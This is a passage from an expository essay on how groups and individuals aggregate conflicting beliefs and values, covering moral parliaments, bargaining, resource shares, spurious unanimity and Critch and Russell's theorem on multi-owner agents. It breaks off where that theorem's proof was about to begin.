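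Compromises are also harder for Ben and Ada to design than for the delegates in Kira's head. A delegate who knows the facts and another theory's values can predict how that theory's delegates will score a new option. Ben cannot work out Ada's score for a new kind of fence from its effect on the trees, so he has to add it to the list and ask her, and she may bluff.

The biggest problem is that real people would find out about the deception, as Newberry and Ord acknowledge. Suppose each villager has ten delegates. If all the delegates vote for their villager's favourite, Fence, Thin and Clear each have a one-third chance of winning. Every villager's expected score rises if Cora's ten delegates and seven of Ada's switch to Thin.

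| | Ada | Ben | Cora |
|---|---|---|---|
| No deal | 50 | 53 | 60 |
| Deal, with a real lottery: Fence 10%, Thin 90% | 55 | 96 | 64 |
| Deal, but the option with the most votes wins: Thin | 50 | 100 | 70 |

Ada agrees only because three of her delegates still give Fence a 10% chance. If the village then adopts the option with the most votes, this chance disappears and she gets no more than she expected without a deal. Delegates imagined in one person's head can't complain about this, but Ada could fairly say that her neighbours had cheated her, and she would be unlikely to make such a deal again. So a parliament of people that promises proportional chances has to hold the lottery and abide by the result.

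### Trading votes across two decisions

In an example from Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, Jenny faces two decisions. She must either kill one person or let two die, and she must give a million dollars either to reducing the risk of human extinction or to supporting homeless people. She splits her credence equally between total utilitarianism and common-sense morality. Delegates for the two theories score the four combinations as follows.

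| | Utilitarian delegates | Common-sense delegates |
|---|---|---|
| Kill one, reduce extinction risk | 10 | −10 |
| Let two die, reduce extinction risk | 9 | 9 |
| Kill one, support the homeless | −9 | −9 |
| Let two die, support the homeless | −10 | 10 |

The utilitarian and common-sense delegates disagree on both decisions, but each group cares more about a different one. For the utilitarian delegates, the donation makes a difference of 19 points and the killing a difference of 1. For the common-sense delegates, these numbers are reversed.

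If Jenny takes the decisions separately, each is a direct conflict between two equal sides, and both Nash's rule and proportional chances voting amount to tossing a fair coin. Two coin tosses give each side an average of 0 points.

If the delegates consider both decisions together, they can trade. The utilitarian delegates offer to vote for letting two die. They lose half a point by doing so, because they give up a 50% chance of something worth 1 point to them. In return, the common-sense delegates vote for reducing extinction risk, which raises the chance of that option from 50% to 100% and is worth 9.5 points to the utilitarians. The common-sense delegates gain and lose the same amounts on their own scale. Each side wins the decision it cares about most and ends up with 9 points.

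Nash's rule also picks this combination. If the default is each side's worst score among the Pareto optimal options, −10, the product of the two sides' gains over the default is 19 × 19 = 361 for the combination and 10 × 10 = 100 for the two coin tosses.

People with different world models can make such trades too. Ada might let Cora choose the market day if Cora votes to send the path round the grove, and neither needs to understand why the other cares. But they may disagree about whether the two decisions are connected. Suppose Ada believes the ancestors will tolerate a market on their feast day if the path goes round the grove, but not if it goes through. She can't score the market day without guessing where the path will go, so the village would have to list the combinations of path and market day, even if Cora thinks the two decisions are unrelated.

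### Which decisions to bundle

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt object that the result depends on whether Jenny takes her decisions one at a time or together. In principle she should consider together every decision she will ever face, but nobody can do this, because even twenty yes-or-no decisions have more than a million combinations. Since any way of grouping decisions is arbitrary, a usable method should give roughly the same answer for small groups as for large ones, but Nash's rule does not.

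Newberry and Ord find the same dilemma in their parliament. Voting on narrow questions one by one may produce a series of decisions that every delegate likes less than another available series. Voting on everything at once can avoid this, but the decision becomes too complex to guide anybody. They suggest using common sense to decide which questions to vote on together.

Both sides gained when Jenny's delegates considered her decisions together, but bundling decisions can also hurt someone. Suppose Ada and Ben must decide whether to dig a well and who gets a spare week of ploughing. If they don't agree, the well isn't dug and nobody gets the ploughing. The well is worth 1 point to Ada and 3 to Ben, and the ploughing is worth 2 points to whoever gets it.

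| | Ada's gain | Ben's gain | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decided separately: dig the well, toss a coin for the ploughing | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Decided together: dig the well, Ada gets the ploughing | 3 | 3 | 9 |

If they bargain over both at once under Nash's rule, Ben's large gain from the well counts against him, and he loses his chance of the ploughing. The village could prevent this by making the results of the separate decisions the default for the joint bargain. Any change would then have to leave both at least as well off, so Ben would keep his 4 points.

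This dependence on bundling is compatible with Hild's finding that action-level rules can be stable when world models become more detailed, because bundling changes the list of actions, while refining a world model describes the same actions in more detail. Suppose Jenny's delegates first consider only the killing and expect a coin toss to settle the donation. The utilitarian delegates score killing one at 0.5 and letting two die at −0.5, and the common-sense delegates score them at −9.5 and 9.5. When the delegates later consider both decisions, "let two die and toss a coin for the donation" still has scores of −0.5 and 9.5, and a choice between the two old actions would still have the same result. The combination worth 9 to each side only becomes an option when the delegates consider both decisions together.

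A defender of separate pooling could reply that action-level bargaining has a similar problem with arbitrary boundaries. A group's choice of how to bundle its decisions may be at least as arbitrary as its choice of a level of detail, and whoever writes the agenda could use this to steer the result.

### Shares of resources instead of votes

Another way to give each party influence is to let it control part of the budget. The philosopher Harry Lloyd proposes this in *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty*. He imagines J, a banker who plans to give away most of her earnings. She has 60% credence in a theory that favours global health charities and 40% in a theory that favours fighting climate change to benefit future generations. Many people would want her to split the money 60/40, but most methods for handling moral uncertainty do not recommend this.

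| Method | Share for global health |
|---|---|
| Follow the theory with the most credence | 100% |
| Add up the theories' values, weighted by credence | 100% |
| Nash's rule, if values rise in proportion to spending | 60% |
| Nash's rule, if the health delegates are cautious | About 50% |
| Property rights | 60% |

The weighted sum in Lloyd's example assumes that each theory rates a dollar for its favourite cause five times as highly as a dollar for the other. If h% of the money goes to global health, the sum is 260 + 0.8h, which is largest when all the money goes there.

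The results for Nash's rule use random dictatorship as the default. The cautious delegates value health funding at the square root of its amount, so they would accept 36% of the budget for certain as readily as a 60% chance of all of it. This weakens their bargaining position, and Lloyd sees no reason why their attitude to risk should cost their cause money.

Under the property rights approach, an agent for each theory starts with a share of J's money equal to her credence in that theory. The agents may spend their shares or trade with each other. In this case, neither agent would gain from trading, so each gives its share to its own cause.

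In another of Lloyd's examples, Kathleen has to choose a career as well as where to donate. Suppose she has 40 working years left and the same credences as J. The health agent starts with 24 years and the climate agent with 16. If the climate agent thinks the world needs more climate researchers, and the health agent thinks it needs more donations, they can trade. The climate agent might buy four years from the health agent with all the money it has and will earn. Kathleen would then spend 20 years on climate research and 20 years as a software developer, and all her spare money would go to global health.

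If climate research required a whole career, the climate agent might not have enough to trade for the other 24 years. Kathleen would then work as a developer throughout and split her donations according to her credences. Lloyd sets the terms of trades with a rule called position maximin. Unlike Nash's rule, it works even for theories that do not follow expected utility theory.

*Wheeling and dealing* (Plant, 2022) describes a similar method called internal bargaining. If one theory favors saving lives and another favors reducing the population, spending on both would largely cancel out. Two equally funded agents representing these theories might therefore agree to spend everything on reducing poverty, if each thinks this is nearly as good as its own first choice. But an agent with £1,000 might prefer to ignore an opponent with £1.

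Some choices can't be split. Plant considers a person with 40% credence that eating factory-farmed meat is seriously wrong and 60% credence that it is fine. The agent representing the second view could insist on meat but has little at stake, so it might agree to a salad in return for something later, such as more time spent on charity work. If it insisted on meat, the other agent might refuse a later request.

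According to Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant, in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, philanthropists already use something like proportional splitting to distribute billions of dollars.

Villagers could divide resources without sharing a world model. If the village has 90 days of communal labour and gives each person 30, Ada can repair a shrine, Ben can dig a pond and Cora can mend a barn. Nobody needs to score anybody else's project unless, say, Ada thinks Ben's pond would disturb the ancestors, in which case she could offer him some of her days to dig it elsewhere.

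But equal shares of labour don't determine what happens to the grove, which the village cannot both fence off and clear. For choices between separate options, Lloyd gives each agent a chance of winning a lottery for the right to decide, so the village would again be using proportional chances.

Plant also raises a problem specific to uncertainty within one person. If studying ethics would shift somebody's credences from 60/40 to 50/50, the agent with the larger share would lose resources, so it would oppose the studying. Ada's 30 days don't depend on anyone's credence in her world model, so new evidence about the ancestors would not take them away.

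### Software for moral parliaments

Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, released a Moral Parliament Tool in 2024. Users choose how many delegates represent each of several moral worldviews, and they describe a set of charitable projects. The tool calculates each project's value under each worldview, then shows how a chosen rule would divide a budget among the projects. Users can compare voting rules, Nash bargaining and a rule that gives each worldview its own share of the budget to spend.

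The worldviews differ on questions such as how much animals matter and how much risk is acceptable, but the tool uses the same description of a project's effects for all of them. This suits a person with one set of factual beliefs. Ada and Cora would each need a separate description, or the village could skip the descriptions and use their scores directly.

### Is bargaining better than adding up values?

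In the 2019 draft of their paper, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively concluded that bargaining is worse than at least one version of the credence-weighted sum, because Nash's rule can rank a coin toss as highly as a compromise and because its results depend on bundling. In the version published in 2024, they instead call it an open question whether bargaining or a sum of rescaled values is better.

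Plant replies to the bundling objection that planning is complicated even for someone with no moral doubts. This does not quite answer the objection, because a person who maximises a single utility function can take unrelated decisions separately and still get the best overall result, whereas Jenny's delegates cannot.

A stronger reply is that rescaled sums can have the same problem. If Jenny rescales the values from 0 to 1 for each decision separately, the two theories tie on both decisions. If she rescales them once over all four combinations, letting two die and reducing extinction risk wins with 1.9 points, and no other combination gets more than 1. Newberry and Ord likewise compare their dilemma about bundling to the choice between narrow and broad rescaling. A sum avoids the problem if it uses one fixed scale for all decisions, but people with different world models have trouble agreeing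 on such a scale.

The objection about coin tosses is weaker if the parties control shares of a budget, because J's money is then actually split between the two causes. Lloyd also doubts that a lottery with the same average result would be as implausible as Greaves and Cotton-Barratt think.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt themselves thought fanaticism was the best reason to resist their 2019 verdict. Plant compares two cases. In the first, a person can save one life for certain or take a one-in-a-million chance of saving a billion lives. In the second, the choice is between saving one life and converting somebody to a religion that has a one-in-a-million chance of being true, and under which a conversion is worth a billion lives. A credence-weighted sum favours the one-in-a-million option in both cases. Plant thinks this is a mistake only in the second. If each theory controls a share of the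 budget, the religion gets about a millionth of it.

Newberry and Ord warn that avoiding fanaticism introduces another flaw. They cite Nick Beckstead's result that any way of handling uncertainty about facts is either reckless about tiny chances of huge gains, too timid about them, or inconsistent across choices. Their parliament is inconsistent, because the results of separate votes on pairs of options can form a cycle.

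A village might still accept this drawback. If Ada said the ancestors' presence was worth a billion times more than timber, adding up unscaled scores would let her decide everything. With equal seats she would have only a third of the votes, and with equal shares of labour she would have only 30 of the 90 days.

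## Agreement on an action for incompatible reasons

Nearly all the rules described so far obey the Pareto principle for actions, under which the group scores one action above another whenever every member does. Some economists and philosophers reject this seemingly minimal requirement when members with different beliefs agree on an action for reasons that cannot all be right.

### The duel

Gilboa and colleagues imagine two gentlemen who agree to fight a duel at dawn, although either could back down. Each assigns a utility of 1 to winning, 0 to not fighting and −5 to losing, which is fatal. Each is at least 85% sure that he will win. At exactly 85%, his score for the duel is

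0.85 × 1 + 0.15 × (−5) = 0.1,

which beats his 0 for staying at home.

With these utilities, a man will fight only if he thinks his chance of winning is more than 5/6. Two men who agreed on the odds could not both be that confident, because their chances add up to 1. They both want the duel only because they disagree about who will win, in addition to disagreeing about who should win.

An action-level rule would allow the duel. The two men's scores for it add up to 0.2, and under Nash's rule, with no duel as the default, the product of their gains is 0.01 if they fight and 0 if they don't. Separate pooling with equal weights rejects the duel because, whoever wins, one man gains 1 and the other loses 5, for a total of −4.

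The total may not always be the right basis for a decision. *Aggregation of Bayesian preferences* (Ceron and Vergopoulos, 2017) compares the duel with a father's choice about his two children's education. He can pay for a three-year degree for each child, or for eight years of study, up to a doctorate, for whichever child does better in the next school test. Each child cares only about their own years at university and thinks they have a one in three chance of doing better. Both therefore prefer the two degrees, although the doctorate gives the family more years of university in total.

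| | Sum of the two people's scores | Total, whoever wins |
|---|---|---|
| Duel | 0.2 | −4 |
| No duel | 0 | 0 |
| One doctorate | 5.3 | 8 |
| Two degrees | 6 | 6 |

Ceron and Vergopoulos find overruling the children as odd as endorsing the duel. They propose a rule that gives weight γ to the sum of people's scores and weight 1 − γ to the group's evaluation, which uses a single set of beliefs and utilities. With equal weights for the two people, this rule rejects the duel if γ is below about 0.95 and favours paying for two degrees if γ is above 0.75. Any γ between these values gives both answers that Ceron and Vergopoulos find natural. But γ describes how far a group already leans towards its members' own judgements, so the rule doesn't help a group that is unsure how far it should lean.

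### Mongin's diagnosis

The economist and philosopher Philippe Mongin described what is wrong with the gentlemen's agreement in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, which he wrote in 1997 and published much later (Mongin 2015). He calls unanimity spurious when people share a preference but not the reasons for it. In his example, a small, poor country with old traditions could build a bridge to a fast-growing neighbour. Some citizens want the bridge because they expect the flow of goods and people to sweep away a way of life they consider backward. The rest want it because they expect so little traffic that the bridge will make life slightly more convenient and leave the traditions they value intact. An international organisation is ready to pay for the bridge, but Mongin thinks it cannot use this unanimity to justify the expense.

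A little algebra shows how such agreements arise. Suppose that act a leads to result c if an event E happens and to result c′ if it doesn't, and that act b does the reverse. A person's score for a minus their score for b is

(P(E) − P(not E)) × (U(c) − U(c′)).

If one person thinks E likely and prefers c, both brackets are positive. If another thinks E unlikely and prefers c′, both are negative, so the product is again positive and both people prefer a. Mongin notes that such cases are common in Savage's framework, which allows people to divide events as finely as they like. If two people rank some pair of results in opposite ways, any difference between their probabilities produces infinitely many spurious agreements.

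His argument against following them has three premises. Whoever decides for the group needs reasons for ranking one action above another. People's preference for an action is not itself such a reason, since they may have overlooked something or may be expressing a mere taste. The decider may use only the members' preferences and reasons. If the members' reasons conflict, the decider therefore has no way to choose between them, and the agreement supports neither accepting the action nor rejecting it. Gilboa and colleagues likewise do not claim that society should stop the duel, only that the men's agreement does not justify it.

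The second premise is the one to dispute. Somebody who believes the gentlemen have a right to settle their own affairs will treat their consent as a reason in itself. Ceron and Vergopoulos add that it is paternalistic to set aside people's beliefs whenever they differ, and strange to do so within a theory that counts those beliefs as rational. Mongin partly allows for this. He distinguishes the Pareto principle from democratic sovereignty, the principle that a political decision is legitimate if it comes from the people, and he doubts that spurious agreement is enough to discredit democratic sovereignty. A village that adopts an action-level scheme because everyone has an equal claim to decide can therefore accept much of his criticism, but it would have to stop presenting unanimous support as proof that an action is good.

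### Why the group cannot have one set of beliefs and values

Suppose that, besides making a decision, the village wants to act like a single rational person, with one probability for each event and one utility for each outcome, and to respect every unanimous preference. In *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation*, Mongin (1995) proved that a group generally cannot do both if its members differ in both probabilities and utilities. If the group has to follow only preferences that everyone holds strictly, it must copy one member's probabilities or one member's utilities. If it must also follow a preference that some members hold and the others do not oppose, no solution exists.

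In a simple version of the argument, each prize matters to only one person. Suppose only Ada wants a jar of honey and only Cora wants a cask of cider. As before, Ada gives rain on the feast day a probability of 0.8 and Cora gives it 0.3.

1. Ada is indifferent between getting the honey if it rains and entering a draw that everyone agrees has an 80% chance of giving her the honey. Cora doesn't care whether Ada gets honey, so she is indifferent too. The group must then also be indifferent, which requires it to give rain a probability of 0.8, unless it attaches no value to Ada's honey.
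2. By the same reasoning about Cora's cider, the group must give rain a probability of 0.3, unless it attaches no value to the cider.
3. It cannot do both, so it must ignore one woman's wishes, give up the Pareto principle, or give up having a single probability of rain.

The contradiction disappears if the women agree on the probability of rain, as Harsanyi's theorem assumes. It also disappears if they have the same utilities, because then no prize matters to only one of them, and the group can average their probabilities. Mongin found that other exceptions may exist when one member's probabilities or utilities are a mixture of other members'.

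Under an action-level scheme, the group no longer has a single probability for each event. Suppose the village adds scores, and the honey and the cider are each worth 1 to the woman who wants them. Then "honey for Ada if it rains" is worth 0.8 and "cider for Cora if it rains" is worth 0.3. An outsider trying to infer the village's probability of rain from its choices would get 0.8 from the honey and 0.3 from the cider.

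The outsider could still rationalise the choices by supposing that the village values things differently in different weather. Mongin shows in *The Paradox of the Bayesian Experts* that the impossibility vanishes if the utility of an outcome can depend freely on the state of the world. The village might claim that rain has a probability of 0.5, and that Ada's honey is worth 1.6 to it in the rain and 0.4 in dry weather. Or it might claim that rain has a probability of 0.2, and that the honey is worth 4 in the rain and 0.25 in dry weather. Both accounts fit every choice about honey, so those choices don't reveal how likely the village thinks rain is. When Mongin adds assumptions that tie the choices to one probability, impossibility results return, although they need stronger conditions.

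So the village has no beliefs to apply to a new question, revise when evidence comes in, or cite when a provincial official asks why it fenced the grove.

### Restricting the Pareto principle

Gilboa and colleagues try to keep a single set of beliefs and values for the group by weakening the Pareto principle. Their version applies only to acts for which all members agree on the probability of every outcome, and it requires only that the group be indifferent between two such acts if every member is. It doesn't apply to the duel because the men disagree about who will win.

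Even this weak condition restricts both the group's probabilities and its utilities. Suppose everyone gives an event E a probability of one half. Everyone is then indifferent between an act that gives x if E happens and y if it doesn't, and an act that gives y if E happens and x if it doesn't. The group must be indifferent too, so if it prefers one of the two outcomes, it must also give E a probability of one half. By extending this argument, Gilboa and colleagues prove that the group's probabilities are a weighted combination of the members'. Because everyone agrees on the odds of each outcome under the acts in question, Harsanyi's theorem then gives the same result for utilities.

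The restricted principle applies only when all the members recognise the events and outcomes involved, and with hidden variables they don't. If Fence has "the ancestors stay" among its outcomes, Cora has no probability to compare with Ada's, so the principle does not apply to Fence. The same is true of the other three actions. The village could instead treat "we fence the grove" as a final outcome, with no further uncertainty to consider. Everyone would then agree on its probability once the village had chosen it, but the gentlemen could treat "we fight at dawn" as a final outcome in the same way. The restriction therefore excludes either every action in the grove or none of them, depending on where people separate an action from its outcome.

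### Almost-objective uncertainty

Pivato and Tchouante restrict the Pareto principle differently. They apply it only to sequences of acts that depend on finer and finer events, such as ever later digits of the harvest, which the village could use to draw lots fairly. People's odds converge along such a sequence, so their scores for the acts come to depend only on their utilities. The restricted principle can therefore constrain the group's utilities but not its beliefs. They prove that the restricted principle holds exactly when the group's utility function is a weighted sum of the members'.

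They consider this an improvement on the theorem of Gilboa and colleagues. They see no reason why one theorem should settle both how to weigh people's interests, which is an ethical problem, and what to believe, which is a problem about evidence. Their separate condition for beliefs covers only acts with two possible results that everyone ranks in the same order. If each member has a single probability for every event, the condition requires the group's probabilities to be a weighted average of the members' probabilities.

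The model still assumes that everyone shares the same states and outcomes. Finer digits can give Ada and Cora common odds, but not a common outcome that involves ancestors. The second condition doesn't help either, because Cora doesn't rank "the ancestors stay" against "the ancestors leave".

### Vague beliefs

Perhaps the trouble comes from asking everyone for an exact probability. Suppose Ada accepts any probability of rain from 0.5 to 0.8, and Cora any from 0.3 to 0.6. Each prefers one action to another only if it does better under every probability she accepts, and otherwise reserves judgement. The group can then respect everyone's preferences as long as it can use a probability that everyone accepts, such as 0.55 here.

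This way out turns out to be fragile. Nakamura (2026), in *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?*, lets plausibility come in degrees. Each person i has a function cᵢ(p), which is zero for the probability distributions p that i finds most plausible and larger for less plausible ones. The person considers act f at least as good as act g if, for every p,

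(expected utility of f under p) + cᵢ(p) ≥ (expected utility of g under p).

So an implausible distribution can block the judgement only if g does much better under it. Nakamura assumes that for each person there are two outcomes that matter to nobody else, like the honey and the cider. If the group obeys the Pareto principle, its utility is a weighted sum of the members' utilities, with weights αᵢ, and its function c₀ satisfies c₀(p) ≥ αᵢcᵢ(p) for every member and every p. The group must find some distribution most plausible, so c₀(p) = 0 for some p. For that p, cᵢ(p) must also be zero for every member with positive weight.

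The group can therefore give weight to everybody only if all its members find the same distribution most plausible. If Ada's most plausible probability of rain is 0.55 and Cora's is 0.56, the group has to ignore one of them, even if each finds the other's figure almost as plausible as her own. The duel is a bet with lives as the stakes, and Nakamura notes that economists have found the same condition for avoiding bets in markets. Traders can reach an efficient allocation without betting against one another only if they share a most plausible distribution.

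Even identical vague beliefs can lead to spurious agreement. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* gives an example in which two politicians compare a reform with the status quo, which is worth 0 to both. In one state the reform is worth 30 to the first politician and −70 to the second, and in the other these values are reversed. Both politicians accept any probability from 0.2 to 0.8 for either state. If the state that favours the first politician has a probability of 0.8, the reform is worth 0.8 × 30 − 0.2 × 70 = 10 to her, so she won't say that the status quo is at least as good. The second politician won't either, because he can assign 0.8 to the other state. A group that respects this shared refusal cannot call the status quo at least as good as the reform, although the reform's total value is −40 in both states.

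### Reasons that concern different things

Ada, Ben and Cora all prefer Thin to Leave. Ada thinks the ancestors are more likely to stay, Ben expects more species, and Cora expects more income. Mongin's definition of spurious unanimity covers this agreement because the three villagers have different reasons. But his argument depends on the reasons conflicting, and here they all favour Thin and could all be correct. Each gentleman, by contrast, wants to fight because he thinks the other is wrong.

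One way to test for this difference is to ask whether everyone could share the same beliefs and still favour the action. No shared odds would make both gentlemen want to fight. In the grove, the villagers pass the test if all three agree about species and income, because Ben and Cora could then adopt Ada's beliefs and still favour Thin.

Isaac Levi's robust version of the Pareto principle is stricter. Metschl explains in *Agents in Discord. On Preference Aggregation under Uncertainty* that it counts a person's preference only if they would keep it after adopting any other member's probabilities. If a gentleman adopted his opponent's odds, his score for the duel would fall from 0.1 to −4.1. If Ada adopted Cora's certainty that there are no ancestors, Thin and Leave would both score 0 for her. She would no longer prefer Thin, but it would still be at least as good as Leave for everyone. Separate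 pooling also ranks Thin above Leave.

Another version of Mongin's bridge example is closer to the grove. This time everyone knows that the bridge will destroy the traditional way of life and make poor people's lives more convenient. One group, the cynics, wants the traditions gone but would rather not help the poor, who might then demand more political power. The other group, the sentimentalists, wants to help the poor but regrets the loss of tradition. Each group thinks the benefit outweighs the cost, so both support the bridge. Mongin holds that their agreement still proves nothing, because each group sees as a benefit what the other sees as a cost.

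This extension is less persuasive than the original argument, because nobody is mistaken about what the bridge will do. If each group values its benefit at 3 and its cost at −1, the bridge is worth 2 to each, so adding their utilities also favors building it. Ordinary political compromises are often like this. Metschl mentions Levi's example of a Catholic and a communist who both prefer a national health insurance plan that prohibits abortion to no plan. The grove is an even easier case, since Ada cares about ancestors, Cora cares about income, and neither objects to the other's concern.

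You cannot tell from the scores alone which kind of agreement a group has reached. Suppose Ada supported Thin because she was sure the timber buyer would cheat the village and never return, leaving the ancestors in peace, while Cora supported it because she was sure he would pay and come back every year. Their scores could still be 50 and 70, but their agreement would be spurious, like the gentlemen's. People can even agree spuriously on a voting rule. In an example from *Robust Voting under Uncertainty* (2025), supporters and opponents of an amendment each believe that more than two thirds of voters are on their side, so everyone welcomes a two-thirds rule.

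Groups can find many such agreements by asking members to predict things everyone can observe. A straw poll would show at least one side that it was wrong about the amendment, and the villagers could ask the buyer for a deposit. Groups can't check beliefs about hidden variables this way. Suppose Ada's cousin also believes in the ancestors but fears them, and supports Thin because he is certain it will drive them away. He and Ada are in the same position as the gentlemen, except that no later event will show which of them was right.

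### Agreeing without a common theory

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein defends what he calls incompletely theorized agreements, in which people accept a particular decision without agreeing on a theory of why it is right. People may want to protect endangered species because they think humans have duties to nature, because they value stable ecosystems, or because an obscure plant might yield a medicine. Judges who disagree about the foundations of law can likewise agree on who should win a case. Such agreements let people live and work together without first defeating one another's deepest convictions. The preference for Thin over Leave fits this description well.

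The defence is weaker when a group has to give reasons. Suppose the villagers agree that they should sell some timber only if the buyer is honest, the birds would survive and the road can carry the carts.

| | Is the buyer honest? | Would the birds survive? | Would the road hold? | Sell the timber? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Ben | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Cora | Yes | Yes | No | No |
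| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Everyone votes against the sale, although for each condition, a majority thinks it holds. Philosophers use the term "discursive dilemma" for this kind of conflict between a group's verdict and its judgements on the reasons. Legal scholars noticed it in courts with several judges, where the verdict can depend on whether the judges vote on the case as a whole or on each legal issue.

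If the village votes only on the sale, it reaches a decision, but no reason for that decision has majority support. Suppose the same buyer returns a week later to buy wool, and only his honesty matters. The village accepts by two votes to one. If he then asks why it refused to sell him timber, it cannot cite his dishonesty, the birds or the road without contradicting a majority of its members. This is a serious problem for a court, because later judges have to follow its reasoning, but it matters less to a village that decides once about a grove and doesn't have to explain its decision to anyone.

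The unanimous refusal may also be more sensible than it looks in the table, because yes-or-no answers don't record degrees of confidence. If the villagers take each two-to-one majority to mean that the condition has a probability of 2/3, and the conditions are independent, the probability that all three hold is only (2/3)³, or about 0.30.

### Evidence that nobody puts together

Unanimity can mislead even when people have the same beliefs and values. Suppose Ben and Cora need bricks. They can dig a clay pit, which is worth 1 to each of them if there is clay under the field and 0 if there isn't, or buy bricks, which is worth 0.6 to each either way. Both start by giving clay a probability of 0.2. Ben then sees grey soil outside a badger's sett, and Cora sees that puddles in the field drain slowly. Each sign is four times as likely if there is clay as if there isn't, and the signs are independent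 once we know whether there is clay.

| Evidence used | Odds of clay | Probability of clay | Better action |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 to 4 | 0.2 | Buy bricks |
| One sign | 4 to 4 | 0.5 | Buy bricks |
| Both signs | 16 to 4 | 0.8 | Dig the pit |

If neither knows what the other has seen, both score the pit at 0.5 and the bricks at 0.6. Under any rule that respects their unanimous preference, the village will buy bricks, although their combined evidence makes the pit worth 0.8. If each sign appears 80% of the time when there is clay and 20% of the time when there isn't, both signs appear in 16% of all cases, and in those cases the village loses 0.2 per person by buying bricks.

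Separate pooling does not prevent this loss if the group averages people's probabilities, because the average of 0.5 and 0.5 is 0.5. The restricted Pareto principle has the same flaw, since Ben and Cora agree on the probability of clay. Pivato and Tchouante describe a more extreme case, in which the truth lies in one of four regions, a centre and three corners. Two people and the planner who decides for them each learn privately that it lies in the centre or in one corner, a different corner for each. All three give the centre a probability of 1/4, so they prefer an act that pays off in the corners, and the restricted principle supports it. Yet if any two of them had shared what they learned, they could have worked out that the truth lies in the centre.

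Pivato and Tchouante call this complementary ignorance. Their principle largely avoids the problem, because private information of this kind does not change the odds that people assign to sufficiently fine events. But the principle only excludes misleading agreements, and somebody still has to combine the evidence.

Sometimes people can do this by announcing their opinions. In an example from Mongin's essay on spurious unanimity, two people each draw a ball from an urn that contains mostly black balls, look at it in secret and put it back. Each then estimates the probability that the total number of white balls drawn is even. If 10% of the balls are white, a person who drew a white one puts this probability at only 0.1, because the other person would have to have drawn white as well. If both say that an even total is unlikely, an observer can infer that both drew white, so the total is two,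 which is even. The two people can infer this too once they hear each other's answers.

Announcing scores would help Ben and Cora in the same way. If Ben knows that Cora started from 0.2 and scores a successful pit at 1, he can infer from her score of 0.5 that she has seen the sign, since without it her score would have been about 0.06. He could infer nothing from her ranking, because she would prefer to buy bricks in either case. But people can infer evidence from scores only if they know the scale and the world model behind them, and they can't learn either from Ada's 50 for Thin.

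It is safer for members to describe what they have seen before they score anything. Ben can then work out how slow-draining puddles affect the probability of clay. This works as long as the observation bears on something in the listener's world model. If Ada reports that her grandmother spoke to her in the grove, Cora may think Ada was just as likely to have this experience if no ancestors were there. For Cora, the report then has a likelihood ratio of 1 and doesn't change her belief about whether ancestors are there, so the village cannot combine it with other evidence as it can with the signs of clay.

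How much the lost evidence matters also depends on why the group is consulting its members. Metschl compares the duel with a panel of experts whose opinions are a neutral decision-maker's only evidence. In an example Metschl adapts from the decision theorist Howard Raiffa, two experts prefer option y to option x, with expected utilities of 5.0 against 4.4 for one and 6.9 against 4.1 for the other. Averaging their probabilities and their utilities reverses the ranking, with 6.0 for x and 4.45 for y. An insurer who hires experts to judge a new policy wants their information, and has little reason to honour a shared preference that rests on opposite forecasts. The villagers, by contrast, will live with whatever happens to the grove. That gives them a claim to have their scores counted even when their reasons conflict, but it doesn't make the scores better informed.

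## Choosing a policy before the evidence arrives

Evidence often arrives after a group has made an agreement. The villagers can prepare for this by choosing a policy for several years and appointing a steward to carry it out. Each villager scores the whole policy in advance, using their own probabilities for everything the steward might observe.

Critch and Russell ask which policies are Pareto optimal when one agent acts for several people in this way. The agent could be a corporation or a robot, but they mainly have in mind AI systems with several owners, such as two nations that might share a system instead of racing to build their own. They find that, to be Pareto optimal, the agent has to shift influence over time towards the people whose models have best predicted its observations.

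### The cake

In their example, Alice and Bob are about to receive a cake, and a robot will divide it between them. Each values a whole cake at 30, half a cake at 20 and no cake at 0, and neither cares about the colour. Alice is 90% sure the cake is red, and Bob is 90% sure it is green. They know each other's views, and they must choose the robot's policy before anyone sees the cake.

If the robot always cuts the cake in half, Alice and Bob each get a utility of 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when the cake is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 0 = 27. Both prefer the second policy, which amounts to a bet on the colour with the cake as the stake.

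A robot that gives Alice and Bob fixed weights cannot match this. Suppose it looks at the cake and then maximises r times Alice's utility plus (1 − r) times Bob's. The colour doesn't affect either utility, so the robot's choice depends only on r.

| Alice's fixed weight r | What the robot does | Alice expects | Bob expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1/3 | Gives Bob the whole cake | 0 | 30 |
| Between 1/3 and 2/3 | Cuts it in half | 20 | 20 |
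| Above 2/3 | Gives Alice the whole cake | 30 | 0 |

When the weight r is exactly 1/3 or 2/3, two options tie, and the robot could let the cake's colour break the tie. With r = 2/3, it could give Alice the whole cake if the cake is red and half if it is green. Alice would then expect 29 and Bob 18. But Critch and Russell show that under every fixed weight, at least one of Alice and Bob expects less than the 27 each expects from the bet.

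### The Pareto-optimal control theorem

Critch and Russell prove that a policy π is Pareto optimal exactly when there are weights w₁ and w₂, neither of them negative and adding up to 1, for which π maximises

w₁E₁[U₁; π] + w₂E₂[U₂; π].

E₁ is an expectation in the first person's own model, and E₂ an expectation in the second person's. This is a weighted sum of the two people's scores for the policy. The theorem also describes what the agent must do at each step. After the observations o₁, …, oᵢ and its own earlier actions a₁, …, aᵢ₋₁, it must choose the action a that maximises

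w₁ · P₁(o₁…oᵢ | do(a₁…aᵢ₋₁)) · E₁[U₁ | history, a] + w₂ · P₂(o₁…oᵢ | do(a₁…aᵢ₋₁)) · E₂[U₂ | history, a].

P₁(… | do(…)) is the probability the first person's model gave to those observations, assuming the agent took those actions. Both expectations assume the agent will follow the policy from then on. The result extends to any number of people.

Whether "exactly when" is accurate depends on the definition of Pareto optimality. In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, Critch (2017) counts a policy as Pareto optimal if no other policy is better for both people. Under the usual, stricter definition, both weights must be above zero, because an agent that gave Bob no weight could throw away something that only Bob wanted.

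The proof has three steps.

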